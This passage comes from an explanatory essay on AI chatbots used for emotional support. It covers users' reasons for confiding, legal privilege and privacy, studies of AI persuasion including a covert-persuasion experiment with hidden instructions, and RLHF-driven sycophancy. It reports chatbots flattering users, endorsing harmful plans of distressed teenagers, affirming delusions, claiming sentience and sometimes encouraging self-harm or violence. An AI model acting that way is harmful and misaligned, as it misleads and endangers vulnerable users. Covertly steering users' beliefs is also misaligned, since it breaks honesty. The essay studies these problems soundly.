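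Only 40% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so wanting to spare others did not just reflect a lack of friends. A further 28% thought their problem was not serious enough for a professional, and 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told one. One participant, who was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, worried that nobody would look after him if a hospital admitted her.

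A search engine with good conversational skills would meet most of these needs without any label of care. It would not get hurt or gossip, and it would be available at three in the morning. A clinical label might even deter people who fear being sent to hospital, because they may expect a health service to act on what they say. Participants also rated emotional warmth lowest of seven qualities they might want in a chatbot's replies, though its score of 3.99 out of 5 was still high. Honesty about the chatbot's uncertainty and limits came first, at 4.46.

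*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) collected diaries, chats and interviews from 24 people who used general-purpose AI for emotional support at least weekly. All 24 mentioned convenience. They came to trust the AI as its answers grew more personal and as they felt in control of the conversation, which they could start or stop as they liked.

People may be drawn to confide in a machine mainly because it is a machine. In a 2014 experiment, Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California had an animated character on a screen interview people about their health. Participants who believed a computer was running the character reported less fear of disclosing and showed more sadness than those who believed a person was operating it.

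Other experiments have found an advantage for the human label. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports that 22 adults talked to two chatbots that followed the same script, and opened up more to the one introduced as a research assistant named Sam than to "Chatbot D12". In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), students exchanged increasingly personal answers with a partner whose answers were written in advance. Students who thought the partner was an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close to it, though they still felt closer than at the start.

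These results can both be true if people put more effort into getting to know a person, as in a conversation meant to make friends, but hide less from a machine when the subject is embarrassing, as in a health interview. If so, companies gain less from the word "care" than from offering a good listener that users don't see as a particular person.

### What protects the words

A person who tells a licensed therapist about suicidal thoughts gets several kinds of legal protection. In the United States, the therapist has a professional duty of confidentiality, with exceptions such as suspected child abuse or a serious threat to someone's safety. Legal privilege also lets the client keep the conversation out of court. The Supreme Court recognised this privilege for federal cases in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the family of a man shot dead by a police officer sought the notes from the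 officer's counselling sessions. The main federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, restricts how the therapist's practice may use and share the client's records.

HIPAA applies to health-care providers, insurers and the contractors that handle data for them. If a clinic gives a patient a chatbot, the company running it is usually such a contractor. HIPAA normally does not apply when the patient downloads the same chatbot independently, even if the app store lists it under therapy, nor does it normally apply to ChatGPT. The protection depends on who supplied the software, so a company can market an app as care without taking on a clinic's privacy duties.

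Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), in *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, criticise companies for advertising therapeutic techniques while labelling their apps non-therapeutic. They warn of a "therapeutic misconception", a term from research ethics for patients' mistaken belief that a study is treatment designed around their needs. Here it means expecting from a chatbot what only a therapist provides. A label of care seems most likely to mislead people about this, because it can suggest professional duties that nobody has accepted.

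Yet people make the mistake even without such a label. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental-health support. Participants treated the chatbots' apparent empathy as a sign of accountability, and wrongly believed that rules such as HIPAA protected their chats. Not everyone makes this mistake. One person Cao and colleagues interviewed pointed out that health professionals have legal duties, whereas chatbot users don't know who reads their prompts.

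A company can also create a sense of safety with a few words. In *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 768 students to imagine a university chatbot. Adding a short privacy promise raised the students' sense of protection by 0.91 standard deviations. The students did not use a real chatbot and could not check whether anyone kept the promise.

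In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company breaks such a promise. In 2023 it required BetterHelp, an online service that connects clients with human therapists, to pay $7.8 million. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp had promised privacy and then passed email addresses and intake questionnaire answers to companies such as Facebook and Snapchat for advertising. In 2024 it brought a similar case over data on nearly 3.2 million people against Cerebral, a telehealth company, which settled for more than $7 million. Both companies sold access to human clinicians, so having a human clinician did not keep clients' data from advertisers. The FTC's general powers over deceptive and unfair practices also cover chatbot companies, but it usually acts after a company has already shared the data.

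Some privacy laws protect health information even when no health professional holds it. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers mental health data held by many businesses outside HIPAA. European data-protection law gives health data special protection regardless of who holds it. Under these laws, a sentence about suicidal thoughts can have the same legal status in a general assistant as in a therapy app.

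Even a company that never sells a conversation may have to hand it over in a legal case. In the United States, an opponent in a lawsuit can ask a judge to make a user produce relevant chats, as with emails, and police can seek them from the company, usually with a warrant. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT had no equivalent of a therapist's privilege. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy gave him little reason to expect confidentiality. *Jaffee* protects conversations with licensed psychotherapists, so a user who claimed that privilege for a chatbot would face a similar difficulty.

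Deleting a conversation may not keep it private either. In 2025 the court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including some that users had deleted. The order stopped covering new conversations in September 2025, but the court later ordered OpenAI to give the other side 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, written by people who were not parties to the case.

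Altman has argued that conversations with AI deserve legal privilege. This would give users some of the protection that many already assume they have, but it could also hide evidence of harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, based their lawsuit against OpenAI largely on his ChatGPT conversations. The privilege in *Jaffee* belongs to the patient, who can waive it. A chatbot privilege would likewise have to belong to the user, and someone would have to be able to waive it after the user's death. Otherwise, the company could use it to keep its chatbot's replies out of court.

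## Changing a user's beliefs

Cognitive restructuring, the central technique of cognitive behavioural therapy, is meant to make people feel better by changing what they believe. It grew out of the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's work with depressed patients in the 1960s. A chatbot can attempt it because it needs only conversation, and the technique can also be used on beliefs unrelated to health.

### The same steps in therapy and politics

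A therapist helping someone whose sister missed their birthday first looks for the thought behind the feeling, by asking what went through their mind when the day ended without a call. The person answers, "Nobody in my family has ever cared about me", and is 90% sure of it. Next, the therapist asks for evidence for and against this belief. The sister forgot last year too, but she once drove four hours to visit the person in hospital. Then they look for another explanation, perhaps that the sister has a new baby and is forgetting nearly everything. Finally, they agree on a test. The person will write down what they expect the sister to say, then ring her and suggest lunch. If she sounds delighted, the person may end up only 40% sure that nobody cares. A chatbot that simply agreed that the family doesn't care would skip these steps.

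Suppose someone believes that a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, would make people stop working. A chatbot can ask what exactly they think would happen, how sure they are, and what they base their belief on. It can mention a large American trial in which people who received $1,000 a month worked a little over an hour less a week. It can suggest that most people would keep their jobs and a few would cut their hours to study or look after children. Then it can ask what they would expect to see in a town that tried the policy, and offer to look up the results. Someone who was 80% sure at the start may be 50% sure by the end.

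The therapist started with a thought that was hurting the client, but the chatbot may have started with an opinion that somebody else wanted to change. The client can also call the sister to check, while the chatbot's user can't test a national policy personally and so depends on the evidence the chatbot selects. A chatbot arguing the opposite case could cite the same trial as proof that free money makes people work less.

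Some designers want to make cognitive restructuring more personal. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) describes a concept for a chatbot modelled on its own user, which "knows what you know" and helps them challenge unhelpful interpretations of everyday events. A company running such a chatbot could learn a lot about which arguments convince that user.

### Consent, openness and whose goal is served

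Therapists, canvassers and con artists all change people's minds. They differ in whether the person agreed to it, whether the person knows what they are doing, and whose goal it serves. A therapy client has asked for help, knows roughly how the therapist works, and is supposed to benefit. Ordinary persuasion may serve only the persuader's goal, as when a canvasser wants a vote, but the person can see this and refuse. Manipulation depends on hiding something, such as the aim or the method, that would make the person resist if they knew about it.

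Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose a man asks a mental-health chatbot for help with insomnia and mentions that he drinks most evenings. The chatbot uses motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out and dwells on people's own reasons for changing. It never says it is steering him away from alcohol. After three weeks he gives up drinking, sleeps better, and believes the idea was entirely his own.

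This resembles therapy in that he got the help with sleep he asked for, but nobody told him that the chatbot was giving more attention to some of his reasons than to others. Human counsellors do much the same, and few people call them manipulative, partly because a client can ask what they are doing and expect an honest answer. A reasonable test is whether the chatbot could have explained its approach at the start without losing his cooperation. If so, it was wrong not to explain, though a single sentence would have been enough. If he would have refused, the chatbot manipulated him, even though he now sleeps well.

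Putting honesty above health can do real harm, since a person with a drinking problem may refuse the help they need. But an exception for health would also excuse any company that felt sure it knew what was good for its users, and companies have interests of their own. The exception would clearly be wrong if the app's owner also sold alcohol-free beer, for example, because the owner could profit from persuading users to give up alcohol.

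Requiring chatbots to be open about their influence would have a greater downside if that influence depended on secrecy, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot promoted certain products to shoppers. About 61% chose a promoted product when the chatbot could persuade freely, compared with 55.5% when shoppers were also shown a warning and a "Sponsored" label, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, the figure fell to 40.7%, probably because hiding it forced the model to hold back. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive.

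It is also hard to tell whether people notice influence. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) infers that participants were unaware of the influence because they found the chatbot that pushed their moral judgements and a control chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. With 53 people, that comparison could easily miss a difference, and someone can notice pressure without disliking its source.

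### What one conversation can do

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to each person. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Argument had once seemed unlikely to change such beliefs, because people were thought to hold them for emotional reasons. Nautilus describes the chatbot as using counterevidence and Socratic questioning while building rapport, which resembles cognitive restructuring.

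The evidence seems to have caused most of the change in belief. *Just the facts*, a later experiment with 1,297 people, tested eight versions of the dialogue. The effect persisted when the researchers told people that the AI aimed to change their minds, and when the AI gave information without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the AI had to persuade without counterevidence. It may also matter little whether people know they are talking to an AI, since *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the method also worked when people thought the AI was a human.

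False evidence can also change people's beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to pick a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it. The ordinary version changed beliefs by about as much in both directions. Participants rated the model that promoted conspiracies as more collaborative, possibly because it supported an idea they already found plausible.

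Arguments against the theories moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. Telling the AI to use only accurate information cut the rise in belief to about 4.6 points, while arguments against the theories stayed nearly as effective. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theories less than they had at the start.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the policy questions, did about eight hours of paid research, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points out of 100, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. Eight hours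 of coaching using the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The AI's advantage came largely from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

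When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, AI raised donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers, but neither affected a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

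How much a conversation changes someone's opinion may also be a poor guide to how much it changes their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. How much people said they had learned closely tracked how much their attitudes changed, but did not predict whether they would act. Similarly, a therapist who persuades clients that exercise is a good idea might not get them to exercise.

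### Eight weeks of covert argument

These experiments paid people to discuss a topic with a model that was trying to persuade them, whereas someone who opens a chatbot to plan a holiday has not agreed to a debate. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot can try to persuade users only when an opportunity arises.

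The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and image features, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to get familiar with it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. One group of 1,422 used a version with secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income. The other two groups used the ordinary assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

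The assistant's secret instructions were to raise basic income at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. Even so, the researchers had given it a good chance of changing users' views, because many Americans have no firm opinion on basic income and the subject is easy to bring up when someone mentions jobs, rent or automation.

Openings to mention the policy were rarer than the researchers had expected. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had seen the policy mentioned at least once, but it had come up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

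Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month differed by 1 percentage point after the eight weeks and by 21 points after the single conversation.

Much of the covert group was never exposed, so the average understates the effect on those who were. If the other 40% were unaffected, the effect per exposed person is:

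0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

Velez and colleagues' own estimate is 0.068. They counted only people with whom the assistant had argued its assigned side, and being in the covert group raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points among those who answered the final survey. Either way, the open conversation had at least five times the effect, so lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Brevity probably explains more, since the sentences that named the policy typically totaled 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one.

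Timing also exaggerates the gap. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up, so they measured the open conversation's effect only minutes after it ended, whereas many covert mentions were days or weeks old by the final survey. If the 0.36 effect faded as much as the AI's effect did in Hackenburg and colleagues' ten-month follow-up, it would shrink to about 0.05, close to the covert effect per exposed person. This is a rough comparison between different topics and periods, but it suggests an open conversation's lasting advantage could be far smaller than tenfold.

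The experiment still gives some reason to doubt that a company could quietly shift its users' politics with a line in the system prompt. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people whose chats offered the fewest, but their opinions did not shift any more. The covert group was also slightly more likely to feel that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company could train a model to persuade or have it argue more often, but users would then be more likely to notice. Participants knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive information, so they may have been more alert than ordinary users.

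### Does rapport add influence?

If a caring manner makes a chatbot more persuasive, companion apps and therapy bots would be especially powerful. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested two parts of such a manner on 407 people in the UK. Participants read about an invented city facing floods, where experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. They then questioned an assistant that argued against the experts. Every version of the assistant used the same arguments, but some added praise and emojis, some explained the arguments through the participant's job or hobbies, and some did both.

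The plain version persuaded people most, though the version with both warmth and tailoring did about as well. Adding only warmth or only tailoring reduced the effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100. The choice of version had no detectable effect on decisions. In every group, more than half of those who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it. The tailored explanations may have diluted the argument with remarks about cooking or football, and praise can look like a sales technique.

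Praise and emojis are a limited form of warmth, though, and nobody had a personal stake in the flood barrier, so the result is weak evidence about a companion that has listened to someone every night for a year. It is consistent with work on conspiracy beliefs. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the debunking chatbot, told Nieman Lab that the chatbot worked just as well when told to skip rapport-building and present the facts, though he guessed that outright rudeness would make it less effective.

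People can also be influenced by a chatbot they don't much like. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a charity experiment with 360 people. Participants trusted pessimistic chatbots less and thought them less competent, yet tended to give more after talking to them. A company that tracked only how much users liked its chatbot could miss this influence.

Rapport did matter in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), where people discussed eating habits alongside a second AI. When the second AI appeared to change its mind, people who had first had a friendly chat changed their attitudes more than people who hadn't. When it kept its original view, people who had chatted changed less than people with no second AI present. The friendly chat seems to have made people more likely to go along with the group, which may matter for apps that let several characters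 talk to one user.

Personal advice is closer to what support chatbots do. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed such problems said they had followed its advice. Giving the model personal details about participants raised the figure only slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%. Even among people who had only discussed their hobbies, 59.5% said they had followed advice. All these figures are self-reported.

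In a five-day trial reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships every day. After the first session, people with a personalised version were less inclined to take its advice than people with an ordinary one. Personalisation did not make them feel closer to it either. Closeness and willingness to take advice rose from day to day in all the groups, so repeated use may matter more than personalisation. However, the trial did not vary how often people came back, and they may simply have been getting used to the task.

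Evidence so far suggests that good arguments and repeated contact change beliefs more than a warm tone does. Tailoring a political message also has little effect. Akbulut and colleagues note that in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tailoring mattered less than the choice of model, its later training or the strategy in its prompt. A warm tone may still increase a chatbot's influence indirectly if it keeps people coming back.

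### From basic income to one's own family

A lack of openings held back the covert assistant, because basic income hardly ever came up naturally. A chatbot used for support wouldn't have this limit, since its users may talk about themselves, their family or their illness in almost every conversation. It also wouldn't need to change the subject, because the user has asked what it thinks.

The political results may exaggerate AI's persuasive power in other ways. A model can produce dozens of claims about tax policy, but it has no information about a user's sister beyond what the user has typed. If AI persuades mainly by supplying facts that people haven't heard, it should be less persuasive on subjects where the user has more information than the model. Strongly held beliefs about one's own life can still change when the model has relevant facts to offer. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*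 (2026), a chatbot reduced belief in people's most strongly held financial misconception by about 30 points more than belief in neutral statements, on a scale from −100 to 100. Facts can often bear on beliefs about an illness too, because a person may be wrong about what causes it or whether treatment works.

The sister's feelings are open to interpretation, so a chatbot can also influence the user in another way. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) argues that a chatbot's questions and interpretations can shape the story people tell about themselves, much as another person's can. Asking "when did you first feel left out?" invites different memories from asking "when has she been there for you?", and neither question contains a claim that could be checked. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking to language models temporarily shifted people's values towards a personal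 focus, so it is at least plausible that these conversations also affect how people see themselves.

Trials of therapy chatbots give a rough sense of how large such effects might be. Their pooled benefit for depression, about 0.21 SD, is larger than the covert assistant's effect and smaller than the effect of one open conversation about basic income. But symptoms are harder to change than opinions, and a chatbot could change someone's view of their mother without affecting their depression score.

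A better study would recruit people who already talk to a chatbot about their lives. Each would name several beliefs about themselves, a relative or an illness, say how sure they were of each, and agree that the chatbot might try to influence one of these beliefs. Whenever the chosen belief came up, the chatbot would respond as usual in one group, offer a more generous interpretation in a second, and only ask questions in a third. Clinicians would have to screen the beliefs first, so that the chatbot didn't nudge anyone with a violent partner towards a generous view of him. Half of each group could get a warmer version, to test whether rapport adds to the chatbot's influence.

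The researchers would record how often the belief came up, how sure people remained three months after the chatbot returned to normal, and what they did, such as whether they rang the sister. An effect near 0.36 SD that lasted those three months would be strong evidence that chatbots can change private beliefs. An effect near 0.06 SD, even though the belief came up often, would suggest that people's views of their own lives are fairly hard to change.

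Detecting small effects requires large samples. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about 16/*d*² people, or 1,600 for a difference of 0.1. Measuring beliefs beforehand could roughly halve that number. Velez and colleagues emailed almost five million voters to recruit their 3,160 participants, so a study of people who already confide in a chatbot would probably need the help of a company that runs one.

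## Reinforcing what the user already believes

A chatbot can also change what a person believes by agreeing with them. If someone half suspects that their family has never cared about them, a few sympathetic replies may convince them of it. A model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests is called sycophancy.

### How training rewards agreement

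In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between chatbot replies. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, then reward the chatbot for replies that score well. The people choosing tend to favour replies that agree with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found this bias in Anthropic's comparison data. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) traces the bias to ordinary human habits, such as preferring information that supports what we already think.

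*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) follows the bias from the comparisons into the reward model and then into the chatbot's behaviour. A small bias can grow a lot along the way. Suppose two replies are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters choose that one 55% of the time. The standard formula for turning choices into scores gives it an advantage of:

d = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2

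Training rewards the chatbot for higher scores but penalises it for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If training finds the best balance between the two, it multiplies the odds of agreeing with the user by e^(d/β), where d is how much higher agreeing scores than disagreeing, and a smaller β means a weaker penalty. With d at 0.2 and β at 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold, so a model that used to agree half the time now agrees 88% of the time. Real training also rewards accuracy, which can favour disagreeing.

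In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. A company could also make a model more sycophantic by accident if it trains the model to sound caring. Dohnány and colleagues cite an experiment by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues in which models trained to be more empathetic became more likely to promote conspiracy theories and confirm users' mistaken beliefs.

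*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that collecting more ratings can't solve the problem, because asking which reply is better confuses quality with agreeableness. That may be true of ratings alone, but developers have other tools, including training methods that specifically stop agreement from increasing. Recent models also differ enough in how often they endorse delusions to suggest that developers' choices matter.

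### When a therapist would stop agreeing

Therapists validate people too. If a client's sister forgot their birthday and the client concludes that their family never cared about them, a therapist might say that being forgotten must have hurt. Hearing this makes it easier for the client to examine the conclusion. The therapist leaves open whether the family cared, while a sycophantic chatbot accepts the client's conclusion along with the hurt.

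Reinforcing a user's belief or plan does the most damage when it is part of their illness. A depressed teenager may feel better after a week alone in their bedroom, and a friend might reasonably say that they deserve a rest, but a therapist would worry that avoiding people was making the depression worse. Flatly contradicting a delusion often fails too, so a clinician is more likely to ask how the person came to the belief and whether they have been sleeping.

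In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) tested whether chatbots would withhold approval. He posed as three troubled teenagers with ten chatbots, and asked the general assistants and companions among them to act as therapists. He pressed the chatbots to take a position on six plans: staying in a bedroom for a month without human contact, leaving school, trying cocaine, taking a knife to school, dating a 24-year-old teacher, and joining AI friends "in eternity", which Clark meant as a euphemism for suicide.

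| Kind of chatbot | Number tested | Harmful plans endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose assistants | 2 | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Therapy apps | 4 | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Therapist characters on Character.AI | 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Companions | 2 | 8 of 12 (67%) |

These totals, summed from Clark's scores for individual chatbots, come to 20 endorsements, although his text says 19. With so few chatbots of each kind, only the companions stand out, and the therapy apps did no better than general assistants acting as therapists.

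None of the ten chatbots endorsed the plan involving cocaine, but nine endorsed the depressed girl's plan to spend a month in her bedroom, with praise such as "mature" and "bold". Six chatbots endorsed only one plan, and for at least five of them it was the bedroom plan. Most could recognise an obviously dangerous plan but missed one that was dangerous because of the girl's depression. Three supported the plan to join the AI friends, apparently without understanding it. Some objected at first and gave in when Clark pressed them. He ran each scenario once per chatbot, on 2025 products. He also praised the chatbots during the conversations, which may have encouraged them to agree.

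*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, a 2025 paper led by Jared Moore of Stanford University, found the same weakness using therapy scenarios. In one, a client claims to be dead and remarks that people still treat them normally. Some chatbots offered sympathy without challenging the delusion. Larger or newer models of the time were not reliably better.

### What agreement does to ordinary users

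Most people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel are not ill, but its agreement can affect them too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged each writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In response to descriptions of harmful, deceptive or illegal acts, they endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

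The team then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done and the other disapproved. People who talked to the agreeable version were about 1 point surer that they were right, on a 7-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies higher and were 13% more willing to use it again.

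In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. The effects were larger, and they were no weaker when the reply was cold or when people believed a human had written it. In letters to the other party, 50% of those who read an agreeable reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who read a critical one.

None of the experiments had a neutral comparison, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. In the live chats, nobody heard the other side of the story, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also measured what people thought straight afterwards, not whether they made up with the other person.

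Agreeable chatbots can also strengthen political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. A brief conversation with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. Yet people thought the agreeable chatbot was unbiased and the challenging one highly biased. One-sided facts strengthened people's views, while validation made the conversation enjoyable, which can bring users back.

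### How a suspicion could grow

Dohnány and colleagues propose that, in extreme cases, repeated agreement can help produce a delusion. They compare this to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Their example starts with someone whose colleagues went to lunch without them. The person wonders whether it was deliberate or whether they are overthinking it.

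A person might tell a chatbot that their colleagues seem to be excluding them, but that they may be overthinking it. A sycophantic chatbot might reply that their instincts are probably right and that people often exclude colleagues in subtle ways. The person then remembers and mentions a meeting that nobody told them about, and the chatbot treats it as part of a pattern. The earlier messages remain in the text the model receives before each reply, so the conversation soon proceeds as if the exclusion were a fact, and the doubt about overthinking drops out. If the product has a memory, the pattern can carry over to the next day's conversation. A friend might have lost interest by then, or asked the colleagues about it.

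Even a sensible person can be misled this way. Suppose they start out 20% sure that their colleagues are excluding them, or odds of 1 to 4. They assume the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if the suspicion is true as if it is false, so each agreement doubles the odds. After five agreements the odds are 8 to 1, and the person is 89% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its replies were not evidence, and the person should still be 20% sure.

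*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how users can grow more confident without getting any closer to the truth. A chatbot is likely to say yes whether a user asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even an ideal reasoner can spiral into a false belief, and calls the spiral "structurally guaranteed". That phrase is too strong for real life, where people also hear from friends and see how events turn out.

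To test their idea, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user, more paranoid in some conversations than in others, and another copy played the chatbot. The more paranoid either side's message was, the more paranoid the other's next message tended to be. But the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and a simulated user can't show how a person would react. Dohnány and colleagues describe much of their account as speculative.

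### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it uses real conversations. It analyses 391,562 messages from 19 people, many from a support group, who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. About half the logs contained invented scientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, a general-purpose assistant, so the reported harm did not require a product labelled as care.

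More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to users or their ideas. In 21%, the chatbots presented themselves as sentient. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%. When users expressed thoughts of violence, the chatbots discouraged them in only 17% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence, 17% and 33%. A language model did most of the labelling and matched the majority of human raters on 78% of a sample, so the percentages are approximate.

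Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 people in the same research programme to estimate who was influencing whom. Their statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion:

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + influence of the user's earlier messages + influence of the chatbot's earlier messages

Each delusional message influences later messages, but the influence fades. A user's message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, with a half-life of 0.5 turns. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and had a half-life of 0.8 turns. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages lasted longest, with a half-life of 2.5 turns, and was the largest in total. Users tended to start the delusional talk, and the chatbot kept it going by staying consistent with what it had already written. Safety tests should therefore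 check whether a chatbot can correct itself after a delusional reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one in the first place.

The predictions got much worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user. This fits the feedback loop, but doesn't prove that the chatbot changed anyone's mind. A user who is becoming manic may write a veiled message, get an openly delusional answer and then write something openly delusional that they would have written anyway. The chatbot will also appear to have started a delusion if the labelling software misses it in the user's message but catches it in the reply.

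### Which came first, the illness or the chatbot?

The main objection to the claim that chatbots cause mental illness is that people who are becoming ill may talk to chatbots more. Mania makes people sleep less and talk more, and chatbots are available at any hour. Delusions have also long involved technology. A 1919 psychiatric paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, and later patients had delusions about radio and television. On this view, the chatbot supplies the subject of the delusion but does not cause the illness.

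Chat logs can't rule this out, because they don't show what would have happened with a different chatbot or none. The logs also come from people who believe they were harmed. Someone a chatbot persuaded to see a doctor would have had little reason to join the support group.

Case reports include patients' medical histories, but these often contain several possible causes. In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot, which assured her that she wasn't crazy. She had no history of psychosis, so the delusion was not just a new theme in an existing psychotic illness. But she had also been short of sleep and was taking prescription stimulants, and both can contribute to psychosis. Olsen and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, reviewed a large set of psychiatric notes and found 38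 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. These reports are enough reason to investigate the problem, but they don't show how often chatbots cause it.

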